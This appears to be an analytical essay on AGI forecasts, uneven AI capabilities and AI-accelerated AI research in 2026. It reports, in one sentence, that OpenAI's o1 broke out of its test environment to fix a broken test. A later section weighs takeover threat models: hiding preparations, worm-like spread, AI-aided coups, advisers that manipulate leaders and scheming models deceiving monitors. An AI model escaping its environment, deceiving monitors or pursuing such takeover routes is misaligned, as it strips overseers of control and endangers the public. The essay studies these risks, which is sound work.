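Expectations about AGI have changed more than the measurements have. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that in late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models led to forecasts that AGI would arrive early. Scepticism followed later in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

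According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster growth since 2024 suggests AGI by around 2029. Marcus ruled it out for 2026 and 2027. Ruthenis thought the world probably had until 2030 and perhaps well beyond, but he also thought only a few insights were missing and guessed that finding them would take 5 to 15 years. Ruthenis and the optimists disagree less about when general agents will arrive than about whether today's methods will produce them.

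Forecasts of narrow skills have recently been too cautious. One group of researchers measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes, though it did too well on the test for a precise estimate.

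In 2025 Hilton forecast something close to the narrow-improvement scenario. He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He expected those jobs to lag by two to five years or more, because laboratories would need to collect feedback from real work, which is slow and expensive. He now says he underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. His forecast deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research.

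## What could such a system do, and what could it not?

In the narrow-improvement scenario, a model's skill level at any task would depend mainly on how easily someone could check the result, how easily a laboratory could reset the task, and how much the task relied on unrehearsed plans. The levels below for proofs, porting and software flaws are extrapolated from what models have already achieved. The others are inferences.

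| Work | Can someone check the result? | Can a laboratory reset it? | Unrehearsed planning | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Some, but failed plans cost little | Superhuman |
| Porting a program to another language | Mostly, by comparing it with the original | Yes | Little | Expert, and much faster and cheaper |
| Finding flaws in software | Yes, because an attack works or fails | Yes, on copies | Some | Superhuman |
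| Designing a machine part | As far as the simulation is accurate | Yes, in simulation | Little | Superhuman on simulated measures |
| Screening drug candidates | Quickly in the laboratory, slowly in patients | Partly | Little | Superhuman at choosing molecules to test |
| Drafting a contract | Partly, with expert graders | Yes, except for later disputes | Little if the deal is standard | Expert on standard deals |
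| Negotiating a deal | The price, but not what a better negotiator would have got | Only with simulated opponents | Some | Expert at haggling, worse at reshaping the deal |
| Choosing what to research | After months or years | No | A lot | Below expert |
| Running a firm | After years, and luck plays a part | No | A lot | Below a competent manager |
| Planning an election campaign | Once | No | A lot | Below expert |
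| Planning a war | Rarely | Only in war games | A lot | Below expert |

Several kinds of work, including drug discovery, are only partly suited to this training. A laboratory can test thousands of molecules against a protein in days, but a clinical trial takes years, and a molecule that binds well may still harm patients. A system could therefore become superhuman at choosing molecules to test while remaining mediocre at predicting which ones will become medicines.

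Contracts have a similar problem. An expert can grade the wording today, but it is only really tested if the parties end up in a dispute, perhaps ten years later. Courts have already ruled on thousands of ordinary leases, so a model can learn which clauses hold up. A new kind of deal has no such rulings to learn from, so a lawyer has to imagine how it might go wrong.

Models already persuade strangers better than professionals do, and they could practise negotiation by haggling with one another over a price. But a good negotiator sometimes discovers that the seller of a business would take less money in return for a promise to keep the staff. Simulated sellers, like simulated voters and the simulated opponents in war games, have only the concerns their designers gave them.

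Most jobs involve several of these kinds of work. A lawyer drafts contracts, negotiates them and advises clients on whether to sign. A model could draft contracts better than every lawyer and still be a poor replacement for one.

### A firm rewrites its software, then enters a new market

Imagine a firm of forty people that sells appointment software to dentists. The software is twenty years old and written in a language few programmers still know. The managers ask the system to rewrite it in a modern language.

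The managers want the new program to do what the old one does, so the agents can get the details from the old program. The firm has records of two million bookings, which the agents can run through both programs overnight to compare the results. Each difference points to a mistake, and the agents can correct most of these mistakes without help.

The managers still supply some judgement. The old program lets a receptionist book two patients for the same time. Some dentists rely on this, so a manager who knows them decides to keep it, even though it looks like a bug. Someone must also decide when the new program is safe to use with real patients.

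Pleased with the result, the managers ask the system to sell the software to vets. They again supply the goal, but this time they have no old program to take the details from. The system does many things well. It finds 3,000 clinics, compares rivals' prices and changes the program so that one owner can register several animals. It also tests dozens of advertisements and keeps the one that gets the most clicks, but after three months only four clinics have signed up.

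It is hard to tell from those four sales what went wrong. The price may be too high, vets may distrust a dental company, or the software may solve a problem that vets don't have. A system trained on sales tasks will know the usual responses, such as cutting the price and sending more emails. Then a saleswoman visits a clinic and notices that the receptionist has no trouble with appointments but spends her afternoons chasing unpaid bills. She suggests selling billing software instead.

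So the saleswoman supplies the correction, and the managers must judge whether one afternoon's observation justifies abandoning three months of work. If they choose wrongly, the firm may not have enough money for another attempt. Once they have decided, the system can build the billing software in a week.

A model might well have suggested unpaid bills if someone had asked it for ten reasons why vets weren't buying. But the scenario assumes that the model would not reliably have noticed that the question needed asking, found out which reason was true, and rebuilt the plan around the answer.

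### Hilton's forecast and the value of cheap proofs

Hilton's 2025 forecast, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, describes a world in which AI is "vastly superhuman" at mathematics but still lags at office work. He uses that phrase for a system that could prove or disprove a statement within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. He expected the world economy to grow by less than 10% a year in this scenario.

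A great deal could still change below that ceiling. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 23 years. At 10%, it would double in just over seven years. Hilton expects that AI could transform labour markets and dominate politics even below the ceiling.

Hilton thought mathematics needed only two things besides scale. One was a way to generate new problems automatically, since a fixed set written by people can't take a model far beyond human ability. The other was reliable translation from ordinary mathematical writing into formal proofs. A commenter thought models might instead learn to check informal proofs robustly, as mathematicians do, and that this ability might carry over to software and other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle but said that machine learning is usually less robust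 than people. If the commenter is right, the system would be superhuman in more fields than Hilton expects, though getting better at checking proofs still wouldn't help it work out why the vets weren't buying.

Hilton also made a rough economic argument for slow automation. AI companies' revenue was then about 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI projected tenfold growth over four years, and another tenfold rise over the next four would bring AI revenue to about 1% of world GDP by 2033. AI revenue has since grown faster than this, so this argument is now his weakest.

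In his later post on the pace of progress in mathematics, Hilton expects AI to be superhuman at theorem proving and other purely formal problems before the end of the decade. He does not revise his forecast for office jobs in that post.

A reader of the original forecast asked how people would use such a machine if each question cost a dollar. Hilton expected it to transform mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. Outside those fields, he thought cryptography and formal verification, which proves that software meets a precise specification, might benefit most. He expected it to help experimental science less, since a lack of proofs seldom holds researchers back there.

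Another commenter thought this might underestimate the effects. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years would cost more. A firm might work completely differently if it could assess dozens of designs a day for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each prototype. The commenter could not name such an industry. Others suggested fusion reactors, whose designers struggle with the equations for plasma, and a mathematical theory of why neural networks learn so well.

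A system that could prove theorems easily could also produce software directly from its proofs. Logicians have shown that certain kinds of proof correspond to programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list has a sorted version contains a method for sorting lists. One commenter inferred that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. That inference holds only for programs whose purpose someone can state precisely, and nobody can write a formal specification for software that vets will want to buy.

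Mathematics itself may depend on more than proofs. Some of Hilton's readers argued that mathematicians are short of good questions and new ideas. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt asks whether a tool accelerates research if it finds the right lemma in a paper but doesn't help anyone have a good idea. The proofs models produced in 2026 weaken his point, since models now do more than look up lemmas. But it is still hard to check whether a theorem is worth proving.

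### Why so much more code has led to so few more products

Software development already offers some evidence of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

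Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold.

The researchers explain this by treating software as a chain in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. If code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, this elasticity gives

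output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weight on human effort would also limit the gain.

Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. They may have been poor, or customers may not have had time to find them, but the data don't show which.

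The firm that failed to sell to vets would fit this pattern, but so would a firm with an excellent plan and too few people to review its code. So the study shows that human work limits the benefits of faster coding, but not how much of that work is planning. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger because the users are already waiting for it.

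### Could people and software supply the missing plans?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler offered an early picture of superhuman AI without a single general agent. He proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One would translate, another would design circuits, and others would develop new services. He called the collection comprehensive AI services.

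Drexler describes how such a system might design a machine. One component talks with people about what they want, and another turns their wishes into technical requirements. The core of the system then generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. People choose among the best designs, and experience with the finished machines improves the next ones. No component needs the goal of changing the world, and consulting people is part of the design work rather than a delay.

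He extends the idea to strategy, arguing that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let people choose. A missile defence system may have to act faster than a person can think, but leaders usually have time to consider a long-term plan.

Drexler's picture is more optimistic than the narrow-improvement scenario because his services would include superhuman planning. He still has people choose the plans, but in the scenario they must also come up with many of them. If vets need help with billing, for example, a list of ten ways to sell them appointment software is useless.

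Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a collection of services. But he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

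The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had already argued that systems built only to advise would come under pressure to act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the slowest step limits any process. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 20 days of human decisions. Even if an AI system did all the other work instantly, the project would still take 20 days. The only way to save more time would be to speed up the human decisions or remove people from them.

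Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to collect, which sources to consult and how long to work on each question will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act when action wouldn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than an adviser. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing.

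Gwern expects people to prefer agents to advisers "unless they're considerably worse". In this scenario, a system without general agentic skill would be considerably worse at running a firm, because firms face unfamiliar situations. Gwern's chess example shows how much this depends on the task. When people and programs first competed as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess programs could practise until their judgement was better than their partners', but nobody can practise entering the same market a million times.

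A scaffold can make up for some of the missing skill. It can store a staff policy and look it up whenever someone arrives late. It can require a sales forecast with every plan and warn the managers when sales fall short of it. It can also have a second model criticise the first, though a critic trained in the same way may miss the same things. All these measures depend on someone anticipating the kind of trouble.

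People can also plan once and let the system repeat the plan. A restaurant chain works this way. Its founders spend years learning what customers want, then write a manual that lets someone with much less experience open a new branch. A system without general agentic skill might run such branches well and ask for help with anything the manual didn't cover. If much of the economy consists of variations on familiar businesses, a few good planners could direct a large amount of automated work.

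This arrangement needs people who can tell when the manual is wrong. Gwern warns that people who only supervise machines lose the skill to correct them. If the system handles all the routine sales, the firm may never train another saleswoman who would notice the unpaid bills.

### Dangers that need no general planning

A criminal who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom already has a plan but may lack the skill to break into its computers. A system with superhuman hacking ability could supply that skill. The same applies to a government that wants to watch its opponents, or a terrorist who has chosen a weapon but does not know how to make it.

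The leading companies now treat such misuse as a serious possibility. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and restricted access to its full hacking abilities. In June Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies judged their own models by their own rules, but because they had commercial reasons not to find their models dangerous, their warnings are more credible than their findings of safety.

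Defenders can use the same skills. A software company can find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and Drexler expects AI services to help detect attacks as well as carry them out. But a repair protects a hospital only after someone installs it, so slow human work may delay defence more than attack. Biological attacks are harder still to defend against, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with a software update.

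Some harmful services would please their customers. Drexler's examples are addictive games and messages designed to appeal to people whether or not they are true. A company can measure within minutes whether someone keeps playing or reading, and can repeat the experiment with millions of people. By the tests in the table, a system could become superhuman at this sort of work.

Accidents are another danger. Gwern notes that a company may replace a person with an AI system that is worse in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper. An agent with excellent technical skills and poor judgement could then control payments or a power network. It will usually perform well in familiar situations, which gives people reason to trust it and stop checking its work. It could then do a lot of damage in an unfamiliar situation before anyone understood what was happening.

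arielb1, the commenter who saw the Hugging Face break-in as a malfunction, thinks erratic agents require different precautions from scheming ones. If an odd situation has disrupted one model, a second model that monitors it is in a different situation and may still work properly. A scheming model would be harder to catch because it would try to deceive the monitor. On the other hand, whatever disrupts a model's judgement may also disrupt its training to behave safely, so arielb1 favours controls outside the model.

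Accidents might also come from many systems acting together. Drexler warns that connected services could behave like an agent with a goal even if nobody designed them to. For example, one service might buy advertising based on sales, a second might set prices based on demand, and a third might order stock based on both. Each could do its task correctly while the three together drove the firm into debt. To find the fault, someone would have to understand the whole arrangement.

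### Would taking over require the missing skill?

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that a system could take control of the world against people's wishes. Byrnes doubts that language models ever could, and arielb1 thinks today's models are far from it. According to arielb1, people plan in unfamiliar situations by building rich mental models of the world and changing them as they learn. This kind of planning is much like having a new scientific insight, arielb1 argues, and language models are bad at both.

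This argument is strongest for a takeover that people resist. A system would have to hide its preparations, predict how governments and companies would react, and adapt when they reacted differently. It couldn't practice in the real world, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. A takeover is less like the tasks laboratories train models on than any other work considered here.

Part of arielb1's case has fared badly, however. arielb1 lists persuasion and planning among models' weakest and most slowly improving skills, but models have beaten professional persuaders. Winning one conversation falls far short of keeping thousands of allies loyal for years, though the ability to do it would help. arielb1 also thinks there is a fair chance that a vastly larger language model could plan a takeover, so even this sceptic doesn't consider the missing skill permanently out of reach.

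*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, takes the opposing view that AI systems become more driven and more like agents as companies train them to be effective. As an early sign, it cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But getting round one obstacle in a computer test takes much less foresight than outwitting a government. If training does produce general agentic skill, the narrow-improvement scenario is false, and a takeover would not show what a system without that skill could do.

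A system might not need an overall plan if each step gave quick feedback. A computer worm spreads by trying to infect one machine after another, with no plan for using them. A system with superhuman hacking skills could spread much further and keep changing its methods when defenders blocked it. That might be enough to cripple the internet, which arielb1 counts among the threats that AI could pose within a few years. But destroying something is much easier than governing it, and a system that disabled the power grid would also disable the computers it ran on.

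How much planning a takeover needs also depends on everyone else's abilities. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, from "superpowers", which give one party a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If several countries have equally good AI hackers, none of them has a superpower. He argues that well-prepared defenders could contain even an AI system that planned better than people. But a system with mediocre plans might take over if it could break into almost every computer and nobody else had anything comparable.

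A small group of people could use such a system to help them seize power, doing the planning themselves. Coups usually need soldiers, officials and technicians who are willing to follow orders, and their refusal can stop one. If AI systems did much of that work, the plotters would need less cooperation. The systems' lack of planning skill would not protect against this kind of human takeover.

People could also hand over control without resisting. Drexler expects leaders to keep the big decisions for themselves, because they can take advice from AI systems without giving up authority. Gwern is less confident. He describes the US Air Force struggling to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the shortage was turning human approval into a formality.

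In the narrow-improvement scenario, leaders would have good reason not to trust a system's strategic advice, but they might trust it anyway because the same system would have proved theorems they couldn't understand and found flaws their experts had missed. It might also be superhumanly persuasive. Drexler warns against training an adviser to get its advice accepted, because this rewards manipulation. A laboratory can measure within minutes whether people accept advice, while the quality of a national strategy may take decades to show. A system could therefore become far better at winning support for its plans than at making good ones.

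## Could it speed up AI research enough to end the scenario?

AI companies would use a system like this to help build its successor. Much of that work is programming, where models would be strongest in the narrow-improvement scenario. If their help sped up research enough, people might find a way to give later models general agentic skill within the few years the scenario covers. That would end the scenario, even if the models that helped with the research lacked that skill themselves.

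### Which parts of AI research are easy to check?

In his Redwood Research essay on large programming projects, Greenblatt sorts AI research by how easy the results are to check and how much the work depends on new ideas. Models should do best at work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, but he thinks little of today's research is like this.

Agents can clearly do some of the work of AI research. Once a researcher has specified an experiment precisely, an agent can write a fast version of the program and check its output on a small example against that of a slow version that already works. Agents can also build internal tools, or test prompts and scaffolds on a benchmark that takes little compute.

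Speeding up a full-scale training run is harder, because the only way to check whether a change worked is to do another expensive run. Some changes also alter the trained model slightly, so there is no old result to match exactly. The hardest part is deciding which experiment is worth running and what a confusing result means, which takes taste that Greenblatt's agents lacked.

But he also believes that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked very fast would speed it up a great deal. He thinks models with moderately better taste might resemble such engineers. People would still supply the ideas, but agents could run large parts of a project alone, perhaps doing months of work at a time.

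### How much can speeding up one part achieve?

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If that part is twice as fast | If it is ten times as fast | If it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
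| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If half the work becomes instant, research goes at most twice as fast, a limit computer designers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work, but they could replace some of the slow work with fast work. Greenblatt imagines AI systems that could do every cheaply checked programming task a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, but were no better than today's models at anything else. He expects that progress would still accelerate massively, perhaps because researchers could learn from vast numbers of tiny experiments. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, though models might learn to review code as well as write it.

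Limited computing power can make the speed-up smaller than the formula suggests. A training run takes just as long no matter how quickly an agent writes its code, and additional experiments have to share the same chips. When Greenblatt gave agents a research task, they used computing power inefficiently and spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code. Either the bottleneck was looser, or much of the new code was worth less than the old.

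Thomas Kwa of METR explored the first possibility. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that each researcher's total output had more than doubled under every economic model he tried. In one model, where extra code can more easily make up for a shortage of other work, output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of other work if the two matter equally, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output.

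Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the second possibility probably explains much of the rise. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. The developers on GitHub wrote about seventeen times as many lines but published only 30% more releases.

### How much of the research do models do?

Anthropic has tried to directly measure AI's role in AI development with an index based on a scale from Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. An AI system "collaborates" if it does large portions of a task under close human direction. It "leads" if it can do most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the top of the scale, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

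In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and models did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. If these grades overstated Claude's contribution, they would inflate the result, though the same bias should have affected the February figure.

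The share of tasks that Claude led is also different from the speed-up it provided. If those tasks had taken 26% of the company's research time and Claude made them instant, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude may speed up research more than this because it also collaborates on a much larger share of the work.

The commentator Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest for models.

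In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

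The intern fits the narrow-improvement scenario because someone else has defined its tasks. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They had agents using Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

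Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may judge work harshly if it approaches their question differently than they did. Still, the pattern matches Greenblatt's experience and contrasts with how quickly models learned to reproduce existing research. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Somebody has already chosen the question, and the model knows what answer it should get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

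Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. In one study, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher's in 64% of cases. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic picked the study's 129 moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that models choose better than researchers in general.

### Is AI progress already speeding up?

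In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The best outside evidence came two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed around 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

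Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A previous estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these models, whose training finished between July and October.

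METR is confident that a faster increase in training computation did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR credits about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI but calls that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI help accounts for a rise to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to remove at least 44% of the time research takes to do this. Greenblatt's cheaply checked tasks probably don't make up that much of the work, so models must either be helping with the rest or changing how people do it.

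Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. The two results need not conflict. If people did half the company's work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the company as a whole would work about 1.85 times as fast.

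The finding surprised some experts who had expected bottlenecks to limit the speed-up more. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Greenblatt had argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI could speed up engineering quite a bit before it greatly changed the overall rate of progress. He thought engineering in the leading companies might be about twice as fast by early 2027. If METR is right, something broader than engineering had reached that speed by October 2026.

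Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a full account would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is helping. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

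METR also warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which matters more for the narrow-improvement scenario. A company whose models improved twice as fast at mathematics and programming, but no faster at running a shop, could produce the same result. The measured acceleration may therefore be narrow improvement happening twice as fast. Even the tests of checkable skills may soon be inadequate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

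Doubling the speed of research would still make the scenario less plausible, because its main claim is about calendar time. If general agentic skill required six more years of progress at the old rate, it would arrive in three at twice that rate. Someone who judged the difficulty of the problem correctly could then be badly wrong about the date.

### Would the speed-up keep growing?

A loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next is much more dramatic than a single doubling. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 25% faster. The following two would take 9.6 and 7.7 months, so all three would arrive in about 29 months instead of 36. If this continued, the time between generations would soon be tiny.

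But researchers usually make the easiest improvements first. If each generation also required 25% more research than the one before, the two effects would cancel and every generation would take 12 months. Progress will keep accelerating only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements. A large speed-up today doesn't show that it will, since the speed-up may be a one-off gain from giving models the easiest part of the work.

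METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details. Public readers have less evidence to judge this by, because Anthropic removed the analysis of those limits.

People could also miss the acceleration by looking only for full automation. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

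### Models that write their own practice tasks

In a narrower loop, which doesn't require anyone to invent a new kind of AI, models could write the environments in which their successors train. A model would write a task and a program to check solutions, attempt the task several times, and keep the task if some attempts succeeded and others failed. It would then train on the tasks it had kept, and the improved model would write harder ones.

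Laboratories have enough computing power to use far more tasks than people could write. A data centre that draws a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, $3 billion pays for 300 trillion tokens. If a model attempts each task 16 times and uses 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for nearly a billion tasks.

The same budget covers far fewer tasks if they are longer. With 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, as in the earlier estimate of training costs, it covers about nine million tasks. That would still be enough for about 375 occupations at 25,000 tasks each.

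Quality is a bigger problem. Greenblatt says that building environments may or may not suit today's models, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is reasonable. He doesn't know how much harm many flawed environments would do. A model that wrote a faulty checking program might also fail to detect when its successor exploited the fault, since both would have similar blind spots.

The loop would almost certainly deepen skills that models already have. For example, a model that can write programs can invent harder programming problems and run the solutions. The loop would also widen the range of trained skills to some extent. It may not be worth paying people to build a training environment for one biologist's way of preparing slides, but it might be worth having a model build one overnight for a few dollars.

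General agentic skill is a harder case. The transfer experiments suggest that an agent learns more general methods when its training worlds differ from one another, and models might produce a greater variety of worlds than any group of contractors could. But those worlds, like a simulated election, would reflect only the information available to the model that designed them. By contrast, when AlphaZero played Go against itself, the rules determined the winner regardless of how the program evaluated the game. If a model had no information about the vets' unpaid bills, it would leave them out of its simulated market, and its successor would never practise discovering them.

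Real records could correct some of these mistakes. A laboratory might give the model recordings of thousands of sales calls and have it simulate customers who behave like the people on them. The successor could then get better at discovering what a customer wants, perhaps even in markets with no recordings. No published experiment shows that this works across very different kinds of business.

The loop would do the most to end the scenario if a model could run it while doing a job. But that is what Dwarkesh Patel calls "dreaming", and running the loop that way would already require much of the skill that models lack.

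### Who would invent the next method?

Byrnes thinks that language models are, and always will be, worse than people at the kind of research that invents a new approach to AI. He expects them to help in the way that shared programming tools and online archives of papers do. Researchers would miss the models if they disappeared, but the models won't help as much as a huge increase in the number or quality of researchers would. He therefore expects progress to continue at roughly its usual pace, and guesses that the next approach will take 5 to 25 years, though it could take less time or more.

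One of his critics accepts this description of the models of 2026, but thinks a fairly smooth series of changes leads from them to dangerous general AI. The critic thinks companies could plausibly make these changes within several years, without any single great discovery. If the missing skill depends on hundreds of modest improvements to training, memory and scaffolds, Greenblatt's very fast engineers with mediocre taste would be well suited to finding them.

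Even if Byrnes is right that the crucial idea must come from people, faster research could help them reach it sooner. Suppose it would take ten years at the old pace, with half spent testing ideas and half on thinking that AI can't speed up. If AI doubled the speed of testing, the wait would fall to seven and a half years, and if it made testing instant, to five. The reduction might be larger in practice, because people often have better ideas after seeing why earlier ones failed.

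A new learning method may also be easier to check than Byrnes's view suggests. Researchers could give a small model an unfamiliar game and count how many attempts it needs to learn it, so a program could compare thousands of candidate methods. Greenblatt thinks some very small experiments may be valuable, but that a shortage of good ideas may limit what anyone can learn from them. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, and finding out takes an expensive run.

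Models could do without human judgement altogether only if they used costly experiments more efficiently than the best researchers do. In March, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of improvement. He gave about a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for that was early 2031. He made these forecasts before METR found a larger speed-up than he had expected, so a reader who trusts METR's estimate should probably move them earlier.

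Faster AI research would not shorten every experiment. A laboratory that does research twice as fast still needs a year to learn whether a shop made a profit over that year. If general agentic skill has to come from thousands of such trials, faster programming will help very little. But researchers will not need that many trials if they can find a method that lets a model learn as much from one shop as a good manager does.
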